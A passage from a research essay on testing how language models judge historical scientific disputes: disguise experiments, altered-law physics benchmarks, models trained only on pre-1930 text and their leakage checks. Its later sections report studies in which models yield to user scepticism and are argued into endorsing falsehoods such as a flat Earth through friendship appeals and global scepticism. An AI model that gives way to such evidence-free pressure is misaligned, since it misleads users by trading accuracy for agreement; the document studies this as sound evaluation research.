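In the *named* condition, the model saw the ordinary terms. In the *blind* condition, the experimenters replaced every identifying term but kept the statistics on how well each account fitted the data. In the *bare* condition, they removed those statistics too. They ran each pair twelve times per condition and shuffled the order of the two accounts.

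| Pair | Named | Blind | Bare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dark energy or grey dust | 67% | 42% | 50% |
| Einstein or Lorentz | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Quasicrystals or twinned crystals | 100% | 50% | 42% |
| Two constructed pairs | 83% | 25% | 38% |
| All sixty trials | 87% | 48% | 53% |

Someone guessing would score 87% or better on sixty trials about once in 380 million attempts, while scores of 48% and 53% are ordinary for guessing. Removing the statistics made no clear difference, so a lack of information about fit does not explain the model's trouble with the disguised pairs.

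However, the model wasn't simply guessing on the disguised pairs, and it seems to have preferred the wrong account on some of the constructed ones. Its blind average of 48% combines a perfect score on relativity with 35% on the other four pairs. On the constructed pairs, it was right in only 6 of 24 trials, and guessing would produce a score that low about 1% of the time.

Relativity probably survived because of its algebra. The theory contains the factor

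1 / √(1 − *v*²)

where *v* is speed as a fraction of the speed of light. Writing *a* in place of *v* hides nothing from a reader who has seen the formula thousands of times. The perfect score therefore shows that this disguise failed, and says little about the model's judgment.

Five pairs is also a small sample. Disguise lowered the score on four and left relativity unchanged. If disguise had no effect, all four scores that changed would still fall one time in sixteen by chance. The paper's claims cover only these five episodes, and a larger model might be better both at recognizing a disguised episode and at reasoning well despite the disguise.

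Einstein's theory would be a reinterpretation of Lorentz's even if both were false, so the model never had to decide which was true. The definition also fits the exploding-stars case awkwardly, because dark energy adds something to the universe instead of removing structure. Some of the model's answers on that pair may have been reasonable even though the answer key marked them wrong.

### Background knowledge that a disguise removes

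A doctor in 1984 knew that bacteria can inflame tissue, that they also settle in tissue that is already damaged, and that antibiotics kill them. A fair judge of the claim that bacteria cause ulcers would use all of this, since none of it is hindsight. If a disguised version of the dispute hides the word "bacterium", the AI can't use this knowledge or any memory it has of the outcome, so a lower score could come from losing either one.

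*PhysGym* (Chen, Piękos and colleagues, 2025) measured how removing background knowledge affected models' performance on 97 physics problems. The model chose values for the inputs, a simulator returned the result, and the model had to find the equation that connected them. The researchers first withheld the description of the problem, then the meanings of the variables, and finally their names, so that *m* for mass became a numbered label. The table gives the share of problems each model solved.

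| What the model was missing | Gemini 2.5 Flash | o4-mini | Claude 3.7 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 66% | 63% | 23% |
| Description | 49% | 41% | 21% |
| Description and meanings | 36% | 32% | 22% |
| Description, meanings and names | 31% | 28% | 12% |

Disguising the problems cut the models' success rate by about half, although these problems involve no dispute whose winner a model could remember. The models may have seen some of the problems in training, but the full description gave them enough information to derive the equation by reasoning, so most of the drop probably came from losing that legitimate information. Success fell most on complicated problems, and with ten or more variables, Gemini and o4-mini succeeded only when they had the full description. However, models solved a few problems only in disguise, which may be chance or may mean that familiar words sometimes mislead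 them.

These models date from 2025, and newer ones may lose less. But the result makes it hard to trust a simple comparison of scores before and after disguise. A tester needs to know how far disguise lowers the score on disputes that no model could remember, and the constructed pairs in *Null Controls* provide a rough estimate. Excluding relativity, where the disguise failed, the model started at 83% on both the historical and the constructed pairs. Disguise lowered its score to 46% on the historical pairs and 25% on the constructed ones. Memory of the outcomes should have made the score fall further on the historical pairs, but it fell less. The paper's controls therefore don't favour recall of the history over the loss of useful meanings as the explanation for the drop.

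### A disguise for the ulcer dossier

Suppose a tester wants to disguise the dossier on ulcers from the end of 1984. One finding could go through two levels of disguise.

| Version | Wording |
|---|---|
| Original | All 13 patients with duodenal ulcers had a spiral bacterium in the stomach, which most doctors think is too acidic for bacteria. |
| Light disguise | All 13 patients with disease D had microbe M in an organ that most doctors think is too harsh for microbes. |
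| Heavy disguise | All 13 cases with property D also had property M, in a place where most experts think M cannot last. |

The light version keeps most of the useful medical knowledge, but a current model would probably recognise it at once, because few other diseases involve a microbe in an organ that seemed too harsh for microbes. The dossier also contains other clues, such as drugs that reduce a secretion and heal D in over 90% of patients, though D returns when treatment stops. The numbers could also identify the case, because accounts of the discovery repeat them, but the tester can change 13 patients out of 100 to 16 out of 120 with little effect on the strength of the evidence. A dossier with a later freeze date would be harder to disguise, because it would include a doctor who drinks a culture of the microbe to prove his point, and rewording can't hide that. The tester would have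 to leave out that evidence or accept that the model will recognise the case.

The heavy version hides more, but it also changes the question. The main doubt in 1984 was whether the bacterium caused the damage or had moved into tissue that acid had already damaged. A reader of the heavy version can still see that M might cause D or D might attract M, but can't use medical knowledge to choose between them. A credence of 50% could be sensible for that version, while 15% to 40% seemed defensible for the original, so the tester can't mark both against the same standard.

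Another option is to move the whole dispute to a different subject. Sores on an invented kind of tree could replace the ulcers, with resin in place of acid and a fungus in place of the bacterium. Foresters blame the sores on too much resin, and two newcomers find the fungus in every tree with sores. The model could then use what it knows about infection and damaged tissue. This is only a suggestion, and the risk is that what the model knows about real trees and fungi could make the claim more or less plausible than the original.

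Whichever disguise the tester uses, they can usefully check it by asking the model in a separate conversation which real dispute the dossier resembles, and dropping any item it identifies. This will miss some cases, because a model may fail to name the ulcer dispute and still associate a microbe in a harsh organ with a famous discovery. Li and colleagues found a similar problem with forecasts, where memory changed the model's probability without appearing in its argument.

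Reversing a finding is a stronger check. If the dossier has a later freeze date and includes a trial in which killing the microbe prevented relapses, the tester can write a second version in which killing it made no difference. A model that is weighing the evidence should then be much less confident that the microbe causes the disease, whereas one that has recognised the ulcer dispute may barely change its answer.

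### Worlds with one law changed

When a test reverses a finding, an AI that remembers the original is at a disadvantage. Several groups have similarly altered the laws of physics. *Can AI Scientists Change Their Minds?* (Chauhan, 2026) describes a benchmark called Synthetic Universes, which pairs simulated worlds that follow familiar laws with worlds that follow close variants. In one altered world, gravity weakens with distance to the power 2.3 instead of 2.

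An AI agent, running in Claude Code with Python tools, receives a table of measurements with neutral labels and has to write down the law behind them. A program then runs that law forward to check whether it predicts unseen data, and separately compares its form with that of the true law. Each fraction below shows successes out of attempts in altered worlds.

| System | Familiar law | Altered law | Predicted well | Recovered the law |
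|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spring | force grows as *x* | *x* to the power 1.3 | 0/5 | 0/5 |
| Gravity | force falls as *r*² | *r* to the power 2.3 | 1/5 | 4/5 |
| Drag | force grows as *v* | *v* to the power 1.6 | 5/5 | 1/5 |
| Pendulum | force grows as sin θ | extra strength for wide swings | 1/2 | 0/2 |
| Two others | | | 1/3 | 0/3 |
| All | | | 8/20 | 5/20 |

Only two of the 20 attempts succeeded on both measures. Two others count as failures because the program couldn't read the agent's answer. The last row deserves little weight, since one of its systems turned out to conserve a simpler quantity than Chauhan had intended and the other had only one run.

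The agent did best at recovering gravity, where the evidence against the familiar law was strong. On a nearly circular orbit, a force proportional to 1/*r*ᵖ brings a planet back to its closest point after it has turned through

360° / √(3 − *p*)

Under a gravity law with an exponent of 2, a planet travels exactly 360° between closest approaches to its star, so it retraces the same orbit. With an exponent of 2.3, it travels about 430°, so the closest point shifts by about 70° each time. In one run, the agent used this kind of shift to reject an exponent of 2 and arrived at about 2.30. Most of the agent's gravity laws still gave poor predictions, perhaps because small errors in the constants build up over many orbits.

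The drag runs had the opposite result. In one, the agent fitted the exponent freely and got about 1.54, close to the true 1.6. It then reported ordinary linear drag, with an exponent of 1, because that was simpler. The linear law passed the prediction test, with errors of 0.023 and 0.084 against a limit of 0.10. Drag brings every moving object towards rest, so quite different drag laws can predict similar paths.

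That run looks like a small case of siding with orthodoxy against one's own evidence, but the agent may have chosen linear drag because it is the simplest law, not because it is the textbook one. It can also be reasonable to choose a law that predicts well enough, even if another fits better. This agent doesn't seem to be unusual, since *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026) reports that agents don't consistently choose the best of the laws they have come up with.

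The failures in the altered worlds don't show that prior belief misled the agent, because Chauhan completed only two runs in familiar worlds for comparison, out of a planned 30 of each kind. The agent succeeded on both measures in both familiar runs. But with only two runs, its true success rate in familiar worlds could be as low as 34%, while its true rate of recovering the law in the altered worlds could be as high as 47%. Chauhan therefore doesn't claim that prior belief had an effect.

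A second planned experiment, also unfinished, would more closely resemble the test on continental drift at three dates. It would keep the altered law fixed and strengthen the evidence in four steps, for instance by showing more of an orbit. An agent that weighs evidence should give up the familiar law more often at each step.

### Familiar and altered laws compared

*SciGame* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2026) made both halves of such a comparison. It took 20 classic laws and altered each by changing its numbers, adding a mathematical transformation or making its inputs interact. In one task the model used the data to choose between the original and altered formulas, and in the other it had to find the formula itself. The table shows the share of exactly correct answers when the models had observations from four experiments.

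| Model | Choose original | Choose altered | Find original | Find altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 98% | 97% | 65% | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 95% | 95% | 63% | 0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 82% | 88% | 67% | 0% |
| DeepSeek-V4 Flash | 92% | 48% | 53% | 0% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 90% | 40% | 55% | 0% |
| Qwen3.7 Plus | 82% | 38% | 48% | 0% |

When given both formulas, the first three models accepted the altered law about as readily as the textbook one. The other three did much worse when the textbook law was wrong. Four observations were enough for the stronger models to reject a law that had appeared many times in their training data. This task is the more relevant one for past disputes, because a dossier also states the rival theories and asks for a judgment between them.

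Zhao and colleagues suggest that familiar laws may stop models from accepting unfamiliar ones, which would explain the zeros in the last column. The zeros could also arise because the alterations can make a law more complicated, and four observations may not be enough to identify it. With the original laws, a model can use what it remembers when the observations are insufficient. GPT-6 Astra's predictions averaged 0.64 out of a possible 1 on the original laws with no observations.

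Zhao and colleagues also tested 24 relations from papers published after the models' knowledge cutoffs. GPT-6 Astra found 21% of the original relations and 10% of the altered ones, a gap of 11 percentage points, compared with 67 for the classic laws. Memory therefore seems to have helped with the original classic laws much more than it hurt with the altered ones. This comparison is rough because the researchers altered the two collections in different ways.

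More experiments seem to help a great deal. In *NewtonBench*, Zheng, Tam and colleagues (2025) made 108 altered laws from 12 familiar ones and set each in three systems of increasing complexity, for 324 tasks. GPT-5, the best of the 11 models tested, recovered the form of the altered law in 76% of the tasks, after about 29 experiments per task, and in 40% of those in the hardest setting. The marking was also more lenient, since it ignored the values of physical constants. The benchmark can't show whether familiarity held the models back, because it had no unaltered laws for comparison and its less familiar laws are also more complicated.

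### What these worlds leave out

Most of the data in these simulations are free of error, unlike Wegener's longitudes. When Zheng and colleagues added noise at a level of just 0.0001 to the measurements, GPT-5-mini's accuracy fell by 12–16%. At least one later study, *Steering Automated Scientific Discovery via Audited Epistemic Exploration*, ran the benchmark without noise. A model could do well in a noise-free simulation and still accept a bad measurement from Greenland, because nothing in the simulation requires it to check whether the instruments work.

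Changing an exponent in a law also leaves its concepts unchanged. *DiscoverPhysics* (2026) makes this criticism of earlier benchmarks, which identify the relevant variables for the model and mostly change the parameters of standard laws. Its own worlds use more unusual forces. In *Can LLMs Uncover Hidden Physical Laws through Free Exploration?* (2026), a model explores a simulated room with ordinary physics, for comparison, and others that each break one law. Even these tests are less demanding than judging continental drift in 1926, which required weighing matching fossils against the lack of a known cause.

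Simulated worlds with altered laws also have no experts. The familiar law influences the model partly as a consensus would, because the model has learned it from thousands of textbooks, but nobody in the simulated world has examined the evidence and rejected the alternative. A tester could add experts who have done so and state how many of them had checked the familiar law independently.

The tester could then calculate exactly how much the evidence should change a judge's view, which is impossible for geology in 1926. Suppose the force is 1 unit at distance 1. At distance 2, it is 0.250 under the familiar law, with an exponent of 2, and 0.203 under the altered law, with an exponent of 2.3. If the measurement errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.02, a reading of 0.203 is about 16 times as probable under the altered law as under the familiar one. A judge who starts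 with odds of 999 to 1 on the familiar law should give the altered law a probability of about 2% after one such reading, 20% after two and 80% after three. The tester could compare a model's answers with these figures and see how much the answers change when the invented experts disagree.

Starting odds would still be hard to choose. A physicist who measured an exponent of 2.3 for gravity in the real world should suspect the equipment, but a model in an invented world may reasonably suspect a puzzle, and puzzle writers like surprising answers. The model could then side with the lone dissenter based on a sensible guess about the author rather than on the evidence. To prevent this, the tester can make most of the invented dissenters wrong and tell the model what proportion are right.

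## Models trained only on old text

Invented worlds prevent a model from recalling the answer, but they also remove the real history. A *historical language model* can be tested on real disputes because its builders train it from scratch on text published before a chosen date. For example, a model whose training text ends in 1913 can't have learned that geologists accepted moving continents in the 1960s. Evans proposed these "vintage" models, and several groups have built them since 2025.

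### Building a model of 1913

Luo, Shinnick and colleagues released TypewriterLM, one of the best documented models trained only on old text, in June 2026 (*A Language Model from 1913*, 2026). It has 7.24 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), which is small by current standards. Its training text dates from 1700 to 1913 and contains 54 billion tokens (words or pieces of words).

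Old books exist as scanned pages, and the program that converts the scans to text makes many mistakes. Luo and colleagues discarded the books with the worst transcriptions and rejoined words that the program had split. They used the same old text to build a *tokenizer*, the list of word pieces the model reads and writes. They then trained the model to predict the next word piece, going through the whole collection about 2.6 times.

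A model at this stage can continue a passage in the style of an old book, but it is bad at answering questions. *Instruction tuning* teaches it to answer by training it on questions paired with good replies.

### Where later knowledge gets in

Each of these steps can let in knowledge from after the cutoff. Library catalogues often date a journal by its first volume, so a filter that relies on that date lets in every later volume. TypewriterLM generated the claim that Czechoslovakia became a republic in 1918, which Luo and colleagues traced to *Mineral Resources of the United States*, a series that began in 1882. An earlier version contained information about the Civil Rights Act of 1964, probably from a journal of the House of Representatives that began in 1789.

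This fault is particularly bad for a test on scientific disputes, because scientists publish in journals and annual reports. A later volume in a series on American minerals, for example, might mention how a geological argument ended.

*Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) describes models trained on 3.1 billion words of Polish from before 1918. It audited the dates of its texts but still reports some risk. A safer rule is to date each text by the latest time someone could have written it. *SciTBERT* (2026) does this for a family of models trained on papers, patents and web pages up to various recent years. Those models fill in hidden words and don't write answers, so the test can't be used on them in its current form.

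Libraries and publishers also add modern text to old books. TimeCapsuleLLM, a small model trained on London texts from 1800 to 1875, sometimes writes "Digitized by Google". That phrase is harmless, but a modern editor's introduction to a scientific classic may say who turned out to be right. Modern AI transcription reads old pages more accurately than older software, but *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) reports that it sometimes inserted modern facts.

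A tokenizer built from modern text also leaks a little information about the future, because its word pieces reflect which words later became common. The tokenizer for a 1913 model shouldn't have "television" as one piece. Luo and colleagues avoided this by building their own tokenizer, and *SciTBERT* has a separate one for each cutoff.

Instruction tuning is the hardest step to keep free of modern text, since the easiest source of good replies is a modern model. Luo and colleagues instead built the replies from passages in their old documents. A reply could contain only words from its source passage and a short list of function words such as "the" and "this", and any number in it had to appear in the passage. A program rejected replies that broke these rules, with some allowance for word endings and scanning errors. Claude Opus wrote questions to fit the best 1,000 replies, and people checked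 them. The team then trained TypewriterLM to write questions itself, which produced another 287,860 question-reply pairs.

The rule keeps modern vocabulary out of the replies, but a modern model still chose which pairs to keep. If it tended to keep passages that sound sensible today, TypewriterLM learned disproportionately from writers whose views were later accepted. Nobody seems to have checked whether this happened. A human compiler who knows the outcome of a dispute can bias a dossier in the same way.

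### Testing for leaks

Luo and colleagues collected 2,344 events between 1700 and 2025 from Wikipedia's timelines and measured how surprising the model found a description of each. The measure is

bits per byte = −log₂(probability the model gives the text) / length of the text in bytes

TypewriterLM averaged 1.24 for events up to 1913 and 1.60 for later ones, while a modern model showed no such rise across the same centuries. This suggests the cutoff mostly worked, but a few later facts could have leaked into the training text without changing the average much.

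The team therefore also asked the model about 1,744 of the events. An answer met the strict standard if it gave the right year and a correct detail that wasn't in the question. The relaxed standard required only the detail.

| Model, after instruction tuning | Earlier events: strict | Earlier events: relaxed | Later events: strict | Later events: relaxed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TypewriterLM (larger tuning set) | 6.2% | 20.3% | 0.1% | 0.6% |
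| TypewriterLM (smaller tuning set) | 3.6% | 20.5% | 0.0% | 0.3% |
| GPT-1900 | 5.6% | 13.5% | 0.0% | 0.2% |
| Talkie-1930 | 34.5% | 53.3% | 0.0% | 0.9% |

The low scores on later events are weaker evidence against leakage than they appear, because the models also got few earlier ones right. If the training text had covered the 1,168 later events as well as the earlier ones, the first version of TypewriterLM would have got about 72 of them right under the strict standard, but it got only one. That suggests leakage at 1 or 2% of the coverage the earlier events had, or about 3% under the relaxed standard, which may include lucky guesses.

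Questions about dated events are also a poor way to detect later science in a model's training text. A tester could instead use names that scientists coined after the cutoff. A model with a 1913 cutoff should assign *Helicobacter pylori* no higher a probability than a made-up Latin name of the same length. If it consistently assigns higher probabilities to the real names, its training text contains later science.

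### Talkie-1930 and its relatives

Talkie-1930 has 13 billion parameters and was trained on 260 billion tokens of English published before the end of 1930, about five times as much text as TypewriterLM. Its sources include books, newspapers, scientific journals, patents and court decisions. In September, *Time Machine Experiments* (2026) still counted it among the largest historical models.

Levine and colleagues used a program that looks for anachronistic phrases to remove suspicious documents, but many got through. An early version with 7 billion parameters could identify Franklin Roosevelt as president in 1936 and list his New Deal laws. The full-size model can also give some details of the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany. Yet it scored 0.0% for later events under Luo and colleagues' strict standard, so a model can pass that test despite leaks its own builders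 have noticed.

Modern models had more influence on Talkie's instruction tuning than on TypewriterLM's. The first examples came from old etiquette manuals, cookbooks and encyclopedias. Claude Sonnet 4.6 then graded the model's answers during training, and a final round used conversations between Talkie and Claude Opus 4.6. Levine and colleagues admit that this kind of grading inevitably makes the model more modern. After it, the early version wrote in bulleted lists.

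GPT-1900, by Michael Hla, has 3.3 billion parameters and a cutoff of 1900. Its instruction tuning used replies that modern models wrote freely. Ranke-4B, from a team of economic historians, is a family of models trained on 80 billion tokens, with several cutoffs from 1913 to 1946. Comparing models in such a family could show how their answers about a dispute change as the training text includes more of what people printed about it.

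Retraining a modern model on old books is easier than training one only on old text, but it doesn't give the same result. In *Domain Adaptation and Reasoning Frameworks in Language Models*, De Bernardis (2026) retrained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on astronomy from before Copernicus. The model then explained the sky in terms of spheres and epicycles much more often. But the share of answers that put the Earth at the centre stayed about the same, both among answers in this old style and among answers in modern terms. The retraining had mainly changed how often the model used the old style.

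### Could a model of 1911 find general relativity?

The best-known proposal for historical models tests invention. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind suggested giving an AI system everything people knew before 1911 and seeing whether it could produce general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* (2026) describes this version. *被谷歌下架的哈萨比斯，对AGI改口了* (程, 2026) reports another, in which the cutoff is 1901 and the system has to derive Einstein's 1905 papers, including special relativity.

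By 1911, Einstein had already published special relativity and the idea that gravity and acceleration are locally equivalent, so the training data for a model with that cutoff could include part of the solution. The data would need to include German text, though, and TypewriterLM and Talkie were trained mostly on English.

Hla's project, Machina Mirabilis, attempts this kind of test using text from before 1900. *Can AI Follow In Einstein's Footsteps?* (2026) describes the method. The tester keeps relativity out of the training text, supplies observations that predate it along with some consistency requirements, and checks whether the model comes up with principles like Einstein's.

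An encouraging answer from GPT-1900 would be hard to interpret. The modern models that wrote its practice replies were trained on text about relativity, and could have included hints of it without naming it. The tester's choice of observations can also help the model. Physicists in 1900 had thousands of unexplained results, and picking out the three or four that led to relativity was part of Einstein's work. Failure would be hard to interpret too, since GPT-1900 does no better than guessing on hard school science questions. Either result would be more useful with a strong model. *Can AI Follow In Einstein's Footsteps?* argues that if AI could rediscover old theories but not find new ones, the remaining problems in physics might simply be harder or impossible to test.

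De Bernardis ran a smaller experiment on whether a model would suggest that the Earth moves. He trained a model with 110 million parameters on 2,851 general books, after removing passages about modern astronomy. He then trained a copy further on Ptolemy, Aristotle and other astronomers from before Copernicus. Each model completed 1,680 sentences, and Claude Haiku 4.5 classified the completions.

| | General books only | With old astronomy added |
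|---|---|---|
| Mentions the Earth moving | 8.3% | 5.7% |
| Clearly asserts that it moves | 4.2% | 3.3% |

This doesn't amount to rediscovering Copernicus's theory. About 94% of the completions were only partly coherent, and one that said the Earth "moves on its axis" went on to contradict itself. The model trained without astronomy texts mentioned a moving Earth more often than the one trained with them. Some of its training books were fairly recent, so hints that survived the filter are a likely explanation. The ancient texts also contained the idea, since Aristotle and Ptolemy both discuss a moving Earth in order to reject it. De Bernardis says that the results can't support strong claims about reasoning.

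### Judging a theory someone else has invented

A test on past disputes requires much less of a model than Hassabis does, because the dossier already contains the theory. In *LLMs can't jump*, Zahavy (2026) divides discovery into a leap to new axioms and the deduction of their consequences. He thinks a language model given Einstein's assumptions could plausibly do the deduction but can't make the leap. He argues for the second claim rather than testing it experimentally, and a test of judgment doesn't depend on whether it is true.

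General relativity shows how different the tasks are. Astronomers had known since 1859 that the point where Mercury comes closest to the Sun shifts slightly more than Newton's theory predicts. The excess is about 43 arcseconds a century. Inventing a theory that explains it took Einstein years. A judge who has the theory only needs to put numbers into the extra shift it predicts for each orbit,

6π*GM* / (*c*²*a*(1 − *e*²))

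where *G* is the gravitational constant, *M* the Sun's mass, *c* the speed of light, and *a* and *e* the size and elongation of the orbit. This comes to 0.1035 arcseconds per orbit, and Mercury completes about 415 orbits a century, which gives 43.

The judge still needs a sensible prior. *The Coherence Principle* (2026) proposes one that penalises a theory for breaking principles that physicists have already confirmed. This prior counts strongly against general relativity if it is based on the physics of 1900, but favours the theory if it is based on the physics accepted after 1905. A dossier for a model whose training text stops at 1900 would therefore have to include special relativity and the evidence for it. Otherwise the model would have good reasons to reject general relativity.

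Judging a dispute is easier than inventing a theory, but the tester learns less from each answer, because a model that guesses will pick the right side about half the time. One clear success at producing something like general relativity would be impressive, since nobody does that by luck.

### How weak these models are

Even the easier task may be too hard for current historical models. Luo and colleagues tested several on ARC, multiple-choice questions from school science exams on which guessing scores about 25%.

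| Model | Text up to | Parameters (billions) | ARC-Easy | ARC-Challenge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TimeCapsuleLLM | 1875 | 1.2 | 30.3% | 22.0% |
| GPT-1900 | 1900 | 3.3 | 36.7% | 23.9% |
| TypewriterLM | 1913 | 7.2 | 43.3% | 27.9% |
| Talkie-1930 | 1930 | 13 | 55.8% | 35.6% |
| GPT-2 XL | 2019 | 1.6 | 50.8% | 28.2% |
| Qwen3-4B | 2025 | 4 | 77.4% | 51.6% |

Qwen3-4B, a small 2025 model far behind today's best, scores nearly twice as high on the harder questions as TypewriterLM, which has more parameters. If TypewriterLM gave continental drift and the expanding Earth the same probability, a tester couldn't tell whether it had weighed the evidence badly or hadn't understood it.

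Part of the gap between TypewriterLM and Qwen3-4B comes from language. HellaSwag tests whether a model can choose the most sensible ending to an everyday description. On topics familiar in the past, TypewriterLM scored 36% and Qwen3-4B 66%. After Luo and colleagues had the examples rewritten in 1800s prose, the scores were 40% and 54%. A test on old disputes reduces TypewriterLM's language disadvantage because the documents are already in period prose.

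Bad transcription also makes these models learn less efficiently. In Levine and colleagues' experiments, models trained on conventional machine transcriptions learned only 30% as efficiently as models trained on human transcriptions of the same texts. Simple automatic cleaning raised this to about 70%. A tester can at least have people transcribe the dossier.

The way the tester collects answers also affects the results. *Chronologic* (Underwood, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) contains 866 questions based on texts from 1831 to 1930. Talkie did best among open-weight models when the researchers compared the probabilities each model gave to the real answer and to false ones. When the models had to write their own answers, historical models couldn't compete with commercial ones. With a weak model, a tester might therefore do better to compare the probabilities of two fixed verdicts, such as "the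 continents have moved" and "the continents have not moved", than to ask for an argument and a percentage.

### Printed opinion

The drawback of those probabilities is that a language model learns to predict the next words of a text, and most texts from 1913 that discuss whether continents move would say that they don't. Without a dossier, TypewriterLM's answer would be closer to a count of opinions in the period's books than to a judgment. The Decoder's *Here is what an LLM that knows nothing after 1930 thinks* reports that Talkie's answers treat a second world war as unlikely and describe 2026 as a world of steamships, railroads and penny novels. Those answers probably repeat what people printed before 1931.

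The mix of sources makes this worse for science. Books make up over 99% of TypewriterLM's text, mostly from Harvard's library. Scientific papers make up 0.13%, or 70 million tokens, all from the Royal Society in London. Some of the books are scientific, but a book usually covers a dispute years after the papers that started it, and often gives only the winning side. Most of the text also dates from the 1800s, so the opinions the model learned may be decades older than its cutoff.

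A dossier gives the model both sides' arguments and the evidence that the books left out. It can also contain evidence from after the model's cutoff. A tester could give TypewriterLM the 1926 or 1966 dossier on continental drift, and the model would still have no information about the outcome unless it had leaked. The outcome has to come after the cutoff, but the freeze date can fall before or after the cutoff.

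Some evidence suggests that historical models can use material that was not in their training data. Levine and colleagues gave models related to Talkie a few example programs in Python, a language from the 1990s, and asked for new ones. The models solved some of the problems, but only with one-line programs or small changes to an example. In one case, given a function that encoded a message by shifting each letter forward, Talkie wrote the decoder by changing a plus sign to a minus.

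The dossier must also be short, because TypewriterLM can take in only 8,192 tokens at a time, perhaps 6,000 words, and the Polish models only 1,024. The papers of the 1926 symposium on continental drift wouldn't fit.

### Which disputes suit which model

| Dispute | Outcome clear by | Cutoffs that exclude the outcome | What the dossier would have to explain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Childbed fever | late 1800s | 1875 at the latest | little |
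| General relativity | the 1920s | 1900, 1913 | special relativity, for a cutoff of 1900 |
| Continental drift | 1967 | all | magnetism of rocks, for the later dossiers |
| Expanding Earth | after the 1960s | all | the same |
| Ulcer bacterium | 1994 | all | antibiotics and controlled trials |
| Quasicrystals | about 1990 | all | electron diffraction |
| Cold fusion | 1989 or later | all | deuterium, neutrons and fusion |
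| XMRV | 2012 | all | DNA and retroviruses |

In practice, Semmelweis's claims can't be used as a test, because the only model here with an early enough cutoff, TimeCapsuleLLM, answered no questions about earlier events correctly under the strict standard. For the most recent disputes, every historical model's training text predates the outcome, but it also predates the science needed to follow the dispute. A dossier on cold fusion for a reader in 1913, for example, would first have to explain the atomic nucleus.

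The disputes over continental drift and the expanding Earth suit these models best, because a reader in 1913 already knew about fossils, coastlines, ice ages and mountains. TypewriterLM suits the 1926 dossier better than Talkie does. Talkie's training text runs to the end of 1930, so it may include the 1928 symposium volume and Holmes's first work on currents in the mantle, both of which appeared after that dossier's freeze date. The 1958 dossier is safer for Talkie.

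Levine and colleagues also built a modern twin of Talkie, with the same design but trained on web pages. A tester could use the twin as a control, giving both models the same dossier on drift and then a version with the best evidence removed. If the historical model's credence falls and the twin's stays high, the twin is probably relying on its memory of the outcome. If neither model's credence changes, the models may be too weak to use a dossier. Nobody appears to have run this test yet.

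## How models respond to consensus, prestige and fringe claims

Historical models are too weak to reveal much about the models people use. The training data of today's leading models includes the outcomes of the famous disputes, but a tester can still keep a claim the same, vary who supports or doubts it, and check whether the model's answer changes. Several studies from 2025 and 2026 did this, mostly with settled facts rather than old disputes.

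### A user who doubts settled science

One person's doubt about climate change is not evidence about the climate, so it shouldn't change a model's credence. The usual worry is that it will, because models tend to agree with their users (*sycophancy*). Cheon (2026), in *Robust for the Wrong Reasons*, tested this with 135,000 answers about climate change, vaccine safety and evolution from three small open-weight models, Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Mistral 7B. Cheon kept the question the same and varied whether the user sounded neutral, concerned, mildly sceptical or strongly sceptical.

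Grades on a scale from 0 to 3 barely changed, because nearly every answer already had top marks for defending the science. Cheon therefore counted phrases that assert the consensus, phrases that hedge, and phrases that present both sides as equally credible. None of the models retreated from the consensus. On climate, strong scepticism from the user nearly tripled the rate of consensus-asserting phrases in Llama's answers, from 0.066 to 0.185, a pattern Cheon calls reactive assertion. Qwen's rate rose by 0.054 while its tone softened (surface hedging), and Mistral's rose by only 0.002 (non-response). A user who merely sounded concerned had almost no effect on any model.

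A model can assert the consensus more often without assigning it a higher probability. A doctor will also say more about vaccine safety to a patient who is afraid of vaccines than to a colleague.

Cheon then used a *linear probe*, a simple classifier, to read the models' internal activity. The probe could tell neutral prompts from strongly sceptical ones every time in Llama and Qwen, but at best 72% of the time in Mistral. Cheon concludes that Mistral seemed steady only because it barely registered the doubt. This may be right, but the reported margins of error imply only about fifty examples per model, and a probe with perfect accuracy might be detecting the sceptical wording rather than anything about the user's opinion. Cheon also replaced part of Llama's internal activity on sceptical prompts with its activity on neutral ones. This restored the neutral behaviour in half of the cases,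 a statistically inconclusive result.

Mistral had been steady, but after five turns of growing scepticism about climate change it began to assert the consensus more strongly, while Qwen asserted it less strongly. Llama's average barely changed, but it became weaker on plain facts and firmer against myths. Strong scepticism raised the rate of consensus phrases in Llama's rebuttals of climate myths by 0.133, but lowered the rate in its rebuttals of vaccine myths by 0.050. Testers who measure a model's deference on one subject could therefore be wrong about its deference on another.

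### Arguments that contain no evidence

Sokol, Ganapini and Chawla (2026), in *Do LLMs have core beliefs?*, pushed models much harder. They tried to talk sixteen models into accepting that the Earth is flat, that the Moon landing was fake, that evolution is false, that Barcelona is the capital of Spain, and that 2 + 2 = 5. Eight models were available in October 2025, and the other eight, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, in February 2026. The researchers appealed to friendship, argued that the model had no real knowledge, exploited its earlier concessions and criticised its style of arguing, but offered no evidence about the claims themselves.

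Every model could be made to give way, meaning that it either endorsed the false claim or suspended judgment. The older models typically gave way within three to eight turns, and appeals to friendship were enough. Some newer models resisted those appeals but yielded to philosophical arguments. They first conceded that everything they believed came from training data they could not check, and then that they had no grounds for rejecting any particular claim.

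The second step doesn't follow, because an argument that works equally well against every belief, true or false, has a likelihood ratio of 1, so it isn't evidence against any of them. A good judge can admit that she has no answer to it and remain just as sure that the Earth is round.

The study shows that such conversations exist but not how common they are. A model failed if it gave way in any one of five runs, and the paper reports no rates. The paper is also inconsistent about whether a conversation stopped once the model gave way. Nobody tested people with the same conversations.

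Sokol and colleagues expect a core belief to survive even a challenge that its holder can't answer. This is a good policy for arithmetic, but Harold Jeffreys held on to his belief that the continents were fixed in much the same way until 1989. In a scientific dispute, a model should give up an established belief when a challenge brings enough evidence and keep it when the challenge is only rhetoric. A tester can check this by adding a page of general scepticism to one copy of a dossier and a new experimental result to another.

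### Does better evidence raise confidence?

In *From Evidence to Belief*, Kim, Kim and Thorne (2025) asked two models from 2024, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, questions with known answers and varied the passages of evidence supplied with each question. The models answered and stated their confidence. These are the averages for science questions.

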